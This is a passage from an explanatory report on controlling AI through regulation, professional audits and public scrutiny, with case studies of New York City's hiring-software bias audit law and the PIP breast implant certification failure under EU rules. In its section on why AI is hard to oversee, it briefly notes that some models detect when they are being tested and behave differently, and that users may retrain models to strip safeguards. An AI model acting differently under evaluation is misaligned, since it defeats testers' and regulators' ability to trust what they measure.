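# Three kinds of control over AI systems: legal regulation, professional evaluation and public scrutiny

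## What legal regulation, professional evaluation and public scrutiny each do

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, score benefit claims, write software and answer questions about health. The organisation that builds an AI system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. Sometimes one firm is both. Most large developers check their own systems, but people outside the firm who don't want to rely on its account alone can turn to three kinds of control: legal regulation, professional evaluation and public scrutiny.

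Legal regulation consists of binding rules that legislatures, regulators and courts make and that the state backs with force. Policy writers sometimes define it more narrowly. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021), a study of British AI policy for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses "regulation" only for the hard rules that governments codify, and "governance" for norms, codes of practice and other soft measures. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, still belongs with regulation because a court can enforce it by having a defendant's assets seized.

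In professional evaluation, specialists judge an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated question or standard. Testers try the system out. Auditors check a system or an organisation against stated criteria and report to someone other than the party they checked. Certifiers, who need some recognised standing, formally declare that a product or organisation meets a standard. None of them can impose fines, so their power comes from expertise and from access, which means being allowed to use the model, read internal records, question staff and publish freely. Without access, even experts have to guess. Independence matters as much, because a developer that picks and pays the evaluator, sets the scope and edits the report can soften the result at each step.

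Public scrutiny comes from people with no official power over the developer: journalists, researchers, users, victims, campaigners, and insiders who decide to talk. They can make a fact embarrassing by drawing attention to it. They can also refuse to buy the product, work for the firm, or vote for an official who failed to act.

These controls are easier to tell apart by the source of their power than by job titles. A government inspector is a specialist, but the inspector's work is legal regulation because a statute gives the right to enter the building. A professor who audits a system under contract is doing professional evaluation. If the same professor tests the public version without anyone's permission, that is public scrutiny, and the professor will see much less.

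### Four tasks, in a restaurant

To control anything, somebody has to set a standard, find the facts, judge them against the standard, and compel a change where they fall short. A restaurant in New York City is subject to all four.

City and state food safety law sets the standard, and inspectors gather the facts. According to the NYC Health Department's March 2012 leaflet *How We Score and Grade*, they visited about 24,000 restaurants a year, looking at food temperatures, hygiene, equipment and vermin. Points for each violation add up to a score, which determines the grade. A general violation, such as badly sanitised utensils, adds at least 2 points. A critical violation, such as serving salad without washing it properly, adds at least 5, and a public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, adds at least 7. More extensive violations add more points. A total of 0 to 13 earns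 an A, 14 to 27 a B, and anything higher a C. A restaurant that misses an A on the first visit gets a second, unannounced one, usually within a month. An owner who dislikes the resulting grade can post a "grade pending" card until a tribunal has had the chance to hear the case, so different people may judge the restaurant a second time.

The health department can close a restaurant that cannot correct a health hazard before the inspection ends. It also makes owners post their grade at the entrance, which lets customers put pressure on them too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in a 2026 description of the scheme, reports that more than half of B-grade restaurants did better at their next inspection, and that residents said in a citywide survey that they used the grades when choosing where to eat. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fear of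 losing diners and how much from the more frequent inspections that poor performers receive.

Diners also learn facts that an inspector checking the refrigerator doesn't, such as who was ill the next morning, and some of them write about it online.

In this example, one city department, acting under law, carries out most of the tasks. For AI systems, different organisations often handle them, or nobody does. A legislature may set a standard when no one has the access needed to check compliance. An evaluator may also find a serious fault but have no way to get it fixed, because no one has the authority to make the developer act.

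### What a guarantee can mean

People ask of any control what it guarantees, and the word has three senses that are easy to run together.

Legal regulation creates enforceable duties. The Food Standards Agency's *How food hygiene ratings work*, guidance for British food businesses, tells owners that following food hygiene law is their responsibility "at all times", which includes the hours when no inspector is in the kitchen. This duty gives the state grounds to act against an owner who breaks it, and may give a customer grounds to sue, but it does not stop the owner from breaking it.

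Another is a finding with stated confidence and limits. The same guidance describes a hygiene rating as a "snapshot" of the standards an officer found on the day. The next visit may be six months away for the riskiest businesses, two years away for safer ones, and even later for some very low-risk ones. Officers also look at how a business manages food safety to judge whether good standards will last, which is about as close as an inspection comes to a forecast. Auditors in other fields grade their conclusions by "level of assurance", roughly how much confidence a reader can place in them given the work behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers outside checks on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out such a scale for AI.

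Even a good finding covers less than it appears to. In New York's restaurant inspections, an A means that the restaurant scored 13 points or fewer on that visit. A kitchen with one dish at the wrong temperature (7 points) and a poorly washed salad (5 points) can still get an A if the cook fixes the temperature while the inspector is there.

The remaining sense is the likelihood that someone will expose wrongdoing, which a study in New York measured. Harrison, Jorder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases*, ran about 294,000 Yelp reviews through a screening program over nine months. The program flagged 893. An epidemiologist read those and discarded 394, many of which said something like "I didn't get sick". The other 499 described what looked like food poisoning, and 468 of those cases were recent or possibly recent. The city's own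 complaint line had received only 15 of the 468, or 3%. Staff reached 27 reviewers by telephone and uncovered three outbreaks, with 16 people ill, that the health department had not known about. Inspectors recorded several violations at each of the three restaurants.

One of those restaurants had a routine inspection two days after the bad meal, and the inspector noted mice and live roaches. But the department did not yet know that three people in a party of five had fallen ill there. It learned this only by following up an online review, so members of the public knew about the illnesses before any official did. Harrison and colleagues add that the search took considerable staff time, so this kind of exposure is not certain and requires work from officials.

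None of these senses means that a system is safe. An AI system can operate under a legal duty of care, pass every test its evaluators thought to run and attract no complaints, and then fail in a way nobody checked for. Combining controls helps only where they do not all fail for the same reason.

### Before release and after harm

Lawyers also sort controls by timing. Farmer and Parker use "ex ante" for mechanisms meant to prevent or lessen future harm, and "ex post" for those that remedy harm or give redress after it has happened. Licences and pre-release tests are ex ante controls, while damages, fines, recalls and appeals against an automated decision are ex post.

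Acting early requires someone to know in advance what to forbid, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" more narrowly than usual, to mean technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and they call most other measures "oversight", including liability, appeals and the reporting of accidents and near misses. Such control works well for a device like a fuel injector pump, because engineers can list every condition in which a limit must apply. They think such limits become impossible to design when the setting keeps changing or nobody has bounded what the system may do. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to these cases than to the pump.

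Finding a problem early prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In red-teaming, for example, specialists attack a system before release to see how it fails, but somebody must then repair the system, restrict it or hold it back.

Controls that act after a harm have better information, because the harm has shown where the fault lies, but someone has already suffered. The prospect of such controls can still prevent harm. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins, writing about government agencies, quotes a colleague's formula that "ex post sanctions" create "ex ante incentives". Officials who expect punishment change their behavior before it comes, which McCubbins calls the law of anticipated reactions in *Abdication or Delegation?*. The same reasoning applies to firms that expect lawsuits. The deterrent is weaker when a firm doubts that anyone will trace the harm to its product, or when the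 possible damage is larger than the firm could pay. If no payment can undo a harm, a late control can help the victim only by deterring the harm in the first place.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known account of how an overseer with limited time learns that something is wrong is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article about how the US Congress supervises the agencies to which it delegates power. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer goes looking for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for affected people to complain and then responds. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress might be relying on alarms, and that the prospect of an alarm could itself keep an agency in line. They were responding to critics who took the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress had given up control.

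In a later essay, McCubbins explains that politicians like alarms because they spend little time searching for trouble, know that the trouble matters to some constituent, and can claim credit for fixing it. McCubbins also thinks alarms are better at securing compliance, because the sanctions that follow hit a particular target. But alarms work only if outsiders can learn enough to object in time. In the United States, they can do so largely because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce that they are considering a new policy, take comments, answer the evidence and keep a record. Where the law does not require disclosure, people often do not know that there is anything to complain about.

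There are good reasons to distrust oversight that relies on alarms alone. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that people who raise alarms have a stake in the outcome, so their reports "are not necessarily credible". Bawn draws on a model by McCubbins and Arthur Lupia in which an overseer can believe a complainant who has gone to some effort or expense to speak, who would be penalized for lying, or who is known to share the overseer's goals. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review later work that found further problems. People report only the errors that hurt them. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high, and an agency's clients report a benefit wrongly refused but never one wrongly granted. Someone with extreme views may also raise so many alarms that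 the overseer stops listening. In Cameron and Gordon's own analysis of elections, an alarm informs voters only if they can check it with almost no effort or expense, because otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake.

McCubbins acknowledges that legislators suffer little politically when diffuse groups fail to take part in the alarm system, even groups with a real interest at stake. Relying on alarms is therefore a sensible way for politicians to save effort, but it is less reassuring for people whose injuries are small, scattered or invisible to them. For those people, a patrol may be the only thing that works.

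Most mature oversight systems combine routine checks with responses to reported problems. New York's inspectors, for example, follow a schedule and also visit after some complaints. In AI, the routine checks are audits, and the reports come from leaks, press investigations and user complaints. The people who respond to these reports still need legal authority or public pressure to get anything changed.

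### The evaluator between the state and the firm

Regulators rarely have enough staff or knowledge to monitor an industry themselves, so they rely on other organizations to help. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add an intermediary (I) to the usual model of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes rules that a target (T) must follow. Influence then runs R → I → T. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who then monitor imported food.

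A regulator brings in an intermediary to supply something the regulator lacks, which may be operational capacity (including access to the target of regulation), expertise, independence, or legitimacy in the eyes of those concerned. For AI, the intermediary is typically a testing company, an audit firm or a certification body, but it need not be a professional one. Abbott and colleagues also count informal arrangements, as when a regulator makes firms publish information in the expectation that campaigners will read it and put pressure on the firms. On that view, the public can also be an intermediary, and a disclosure law is partly a way of making it one.

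Adding an intermediary, such as an auditor, creates more ways for regulation to go wrong. Theorists of regulation have long worried about capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator. Abbott and colleagues describe three more versions. The regulated company may dominate the intermediary, most easily when the company pays for the audit and can switch to a more lenient auditor. The intermediary may dominate the regulator, which depends on it for knowledge. The regulator may also dominate the intermediary and use it to appear active.

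An emerging auditing industry can subtly distort regulation. Inspection firms tend to prefer checking documents to checking on the ground, because documents are cheaper to review and easier to review consistently. They therefore press for rules that an auditor can verify from a desk. An AI law shaped by this pressure might require a developer to have a risk policy on file without requiring anyone to examine how the model behaves.

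The usual remedy is to have accreditation bodies assess whether auditors are competent. These bodies may themselves need accreditation from a higher authority. The chain could continue indefinitely, but in practice it stops at a body everyone has agreed to trust.

### Why AI is a hard case

Developers hold most of the facts about their AI systems. Farmer and Parker observed in 2021 that these systems are often complex and opaque, that they fall under several existing regulators or under none, and that developers had few duties to disclose how and where the systems operate. Governments have since added such duties, but regulators still depend heavily on the developer to find out what happened during a model's training. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer, and they usually have fewer rights than regulators.

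Before an auditor finishes a report, a developer can also retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives at the start of each conversation, or connect it to new tools. This worsens the snapshot problem of the restaurant rating, since the report may describe a version that is no longer in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes continuous assurance, which responds to changes in risk, in its design for audits.

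An AI system may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Testers try a sample of situations, and millions of users will find others. Some users also change the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a person who reaches a model through its programming interface and replaces its standing instructions, or trains it further to undo its safeguards. Some models can also detect cues that they are being tested and respond differently when they do.

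The public also has trouble recognizing when an AI system has made a mistake. A diner with food poisoning knows that something went wrong and can usually guess where. But when a scoring system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person sees only their own refusal, not how the system treated other applicants, and may not know that a machine was involved.

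## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Employers that receive hundreds of applications for a job often use software to score, rank or filter them. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of such commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early study of how employers responded. The city's Local Law 144 combines all three kinds of control. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for unequal results by sex and race. They must then tell applicants about the tool and publish a summary of the audit, which applicants, journalists and researchers can examine.

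The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, proposed two versions of the detailed rules, took comments on both from employers, software vendors and campaigners, and adopted a final version in April 2023. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites, with the date they began using the tool. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

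Employers can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on their careers page that does not mention any particular job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) states that the rules do not require employers to provide one. Other laws may require it, for instance when an applicant has a disability. Otherwise, an applicant who objects to the software may have no option except not to apply.

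The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees whom the employer is considering for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés and selects people to invite to apply.

The definition of the tool has caused the most trouble. The software must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department read that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A firm that gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating therefore needs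 no audit, as long as the score cannot override the recruiter, while a firm that gives the same software's score 60% of the weight does need one. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts, and Wright and colleagues note that outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

The penalty for a first violation of Local Law 144 is up to $500, and for each later one it is between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although it is unclear whether employers would pay per tool, per applicant or per job posting. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. Applicants cannot sue under the law itself, but they keep any rights they have under discrimination law.

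All these duties fall on the employer. The city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than developers based elsewhere. But most employers lease their software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The auditor must not have helped build or distribute the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. However, the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

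### The impact ratio

At the centre of the audit is a number called the impact ratio. For software that selects candidates, the formula is:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women for an interview. The selection rate is 60/200, or 30%, for men and 36/150, or 24%, for women. The men's impact ratio is 1.00 because they have the highest selection rate. The women's is 24/30, or 0.80.

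Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal anti-discrimination practice that American employers know well, a ratio below 0.80 suggests disparate impact, in which a procedure that looks neutral works against one group. The women in the example only just reach this threshold, since their ratio would be 0.78 if 35 had been selected instead of 36. A low ratio is a reason to investigate further but does not prove discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is high. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would normally investigate only after a complaint.

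Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate this ratio but sets no pass mark and gives nobody the task of judging the result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The City of New York says in its published FAQ that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", but that discrimination laws still apply. Complaints about discrimination go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

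Many tools score every applicant instead of selecting some. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way. In one of the department's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men. The rules attach no consequence to these ratios.

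Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined ratios can show disparities that don't appear in the separate ones. In another of the department's examples, a résumé screener assesses 2,571 people. The ratio for women as a whole is 0.979, which looks reassuring, while the ratio for Black men is 0.806. The lowest ratio, 0.789, is for the 17 Native American women, of whom the software selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

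Ratios for such small groups are unstable, so auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women fall under that limit, but the published summary must still give their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors had left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

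### What the audit does not test

An impact ratio does not measure whether the software picks good workers. A program that selected applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group but would be useless to the employer. An audit can meet every requirement of the law without comparing the scores with later job performance.

The audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity but don't have to cover age or disability, even though the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

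A ratio based on the median can also miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.00. But if the ten highest scorers are all men, an employer that interviews only those ten will interview no women.

An auditor may pool records from many employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. A pooled ratio near 1.00 may hide a low ratio at a single employer. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where the data came from. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex, so the calculation excludes people who leave those boxes blank.

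*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as its case study, notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits can therefore both be valid under the law but differ greatly in what they show. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the matters that need attention. They work for a firm that sells a broader kind of audit, so they have an interest in making this criticism, but the gaps are evident in the rules themselves.

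### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for what employers had published, as a job seeker might. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Twenty-six replied, and their replies led to two more audit reports.

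Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report, 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had done both. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had an opening in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) suggests that public reports were also rare beyond this sample and after the law's first months. By early November 2024 they had found 44 public reports, covering 116 bias audits, and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

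Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website, so the study cannot show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software at all, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law's definition does not cover the software it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have a finished audit that its lawyers advised against posting.

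Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. They could count the employers that had complied but not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 firms that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

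Regulators often leave firms to work out whether a rule applies to them. That does more damage under New York City's bias audit law because the law depends on outsiders reading what firms post. Every restaurant in the city is supposed to display a grade card at its entrance, so a diner who doesn't see one knows that something is wrong. But a job applicant who finds no bias audit can't tell whether the firm broke the law or the law didn't apply to it.

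The audits that employers published are poor evidence of how fair hiring software is in general. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The EEOC or a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in court, where losing may cost an employer far more than the city's fines.

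Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average when they failed to find a notice or a report. None of the reports that did exist explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and the rules do not even require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a more unequal outcome. Applicants also have no figures for human recruiters to compare with the software's, because no law makes employers publish them.

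### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state's auditors interviewed staff at the department and at the city's technology office and human rights commission. They also read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and looked again at 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed.

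The department had found one problem among the 32, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They remain potential violations because the Comptroller does not decide whether an employer broke the law. Differences of judgement may explain some of the gap, but the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the rules.

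The city took all 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, which had identified employers with published audits. It therefore relied on members of the public for its leads, and its sample left out any firm that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The department was supposed to learn of such firms through complaints, but three-quarters of the test calls about hiring software never reached it. Staff sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The department's website also gave no clear instructions. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints over the two years.

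This fire-alarm oversight is poorly suited to hiring because most rejected applicants cannot tell whether software played a part in the decision. Anyone who suspected it had and called 311 would probably not have reached the right agency.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations by other means. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

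The first part of that reply is weak, because a department that waits for complaints, loses most of those made by telephone and reviews only firms with published audits would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The department's point about resources is harder to dismiss, and its powers may also be limited. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive power to investigate or demand documents, while Timko and Schmidt say that the law permits proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempts it. Both could be right if the department can open a case on its own initiative but cannot use this law to make an employer hand over its records.

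### The case for a first step

Wright and colleagues still think the law has been worthwhile. They see its main benefit inside firms, where employers have to measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it at all. One company told them it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring for its New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the software even though nobody was enforcing the law. The law has also created work for auditors and made some figures public.

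It is unknown whether any of this has reduced discrimination. An employer that drops its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software. Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also have employers file their reports in one public place, and suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio.

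Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, so its law sets a standard for results, which New York City's does not. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from the city's but requires detailed notices instead of bias audits. It also allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test that New York City's law does not, because a good result may help them in court, though they don't have to publish a bad one.

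Cunningham and Witt described the same basic duties in New York City in August 2026 as in 2023, and expected tougher enforcement if the department acted on the Comptroller's advice. In September the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, used *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) to call for further rules on AI. The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients that November, reports that the department has more money and staff and is enforcing more aggressively across its work. A shortage of resources is therefore a weaker reason for the department to wait for complaints than it was in 2025.

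## European product certification, from breast implants to high-risk AI

New York City requires an audit of hiring software but sets no pass mark. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including software that ranks job applicants, and will forbid companies to sell systems that don't meet them. To check compliance, legislators adopted the method Europe has long used to certify machines, lifts, toys and medical devices. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the law, and for some of the riskier products a private firm, called a notified body, must approve it first.

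A notified body is a testing or certification firm that a national government has judged competent and notified to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the firm. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the firm is an intermediary that does the regulator's work, and the manufacturer is the target of regulation. The best-known failure of this arrangement involved breast implants.

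### Eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants used in many countries. In 1997 it engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, as its notified body. TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design dossier, which described the implant and its materials, including a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil. TÜV approved the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009.

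From October 2002, PIP was filling implants with a different, industrial silicone, and TÜV did not notice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The EU directive then in force allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and run tests, but did not explicitly require either.

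In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. PIP gave TÜV's auditors design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions that all described the gel it had declared. If such documents are in order, an auditor who only compares them with the manufacturer's procedures will approve a bad product.

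But PIP's paperwork did not fully hide its use of unapproved gel. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set out what a criminal investigation had found. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but left the NuSil entries. Those entries showed purchases dropping sharply from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming.

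Inspectors from the French state's health products agency uncovered the fraud on March 16 and 17, 2010, when they visited PIP and found that many implants contained a gel other than NuSil's. Complaints had given little warning. TÜV's lawyers, citing a report by the French health authorities, told the court that the rupture rate for PIP's gel implants was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' rates, and rose only at the end of 2009. A patient could not see which gel her implants contained, and ruptures looked much the same with either gel.

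About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, and a court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Because PIP was insolvent, patients seeking compensation turned to the certifier.

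### What the certifier owed the patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification existed to get products lawfully onto the market, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

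The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take every step needed to find out whether its certificate could remain valid. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device. Whether those people can claim damages from a careless notified body depends on national law. National courts must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to bring.

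The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. French courts reached a different result by asking what counts as evidence. The Cour de cassation accepted that TÜV had no standing duty to search for fraud. But TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during audits from November 2004, and some told investigators that verifying raw material supplies was one of the first steps in such an audit. In the court's view, a year with 20,000 implants and no approved gel was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have been enough.

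TÜV replied that such a comparison is harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have to pick one gel out of many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This is a reasonable answer for a shortfall of 10 or 20%, but a weak one when purchases are zero. TÜV also points out, correctly, that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a firm can be both deceived and careless.

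The litigation was slow and erratic. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris held two TÜV companies liable and awarded patients provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000. It limited the companies' liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

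The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence heard a second, larger case. According to its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose papers did not prove that they had the certified model. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault but struck down the order to pay. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have caught it in November 2004. The question of damages went to a court in Lyon, 13 years after the inspection. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 under which the certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made.

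Courts eventually held the certifier liable, and other notified bodies know this. But compensation for patients came late, was small, and left out thousands who could not find the right documents.

The EU also rewrote its medical device law, which since 2021 has required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices during each visit.

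### How an AI system gets its CE mark

Under the AI Act, a developer that sells a system under its own name is a "provider". Before the sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

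Many of the requirements are open-ended, such as the requirement that a system reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify what these requirements involve in practice. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and company engineers do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" to serve the same purpose.

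The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on kettles and pacemakers. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though people often take it for an official seal of approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. Without a number, it is quite possible that nobody outside the company has examined the product.

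Article 43 of the EU AI Act provides two routes to the mark. Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality system and technical documentation against the Act. Under the other route, a notified body examines both. Annex VII gives that body stronger powers than TÜV used at PIP. The body can see the data used for training and testing, demand more tests, and run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model itself. It must also audit the quality system periodically after approval. The annex does not require unannounced visits, which were the main lesson lawmakers drew from PIP for medical devices.

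### Most high-risk systems need no outside check

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk. AI systems can also be high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products, or are such products themselves. The category determines whether an outsider must examine a system before sale.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties begin |
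|---|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | December 2, 2027 |
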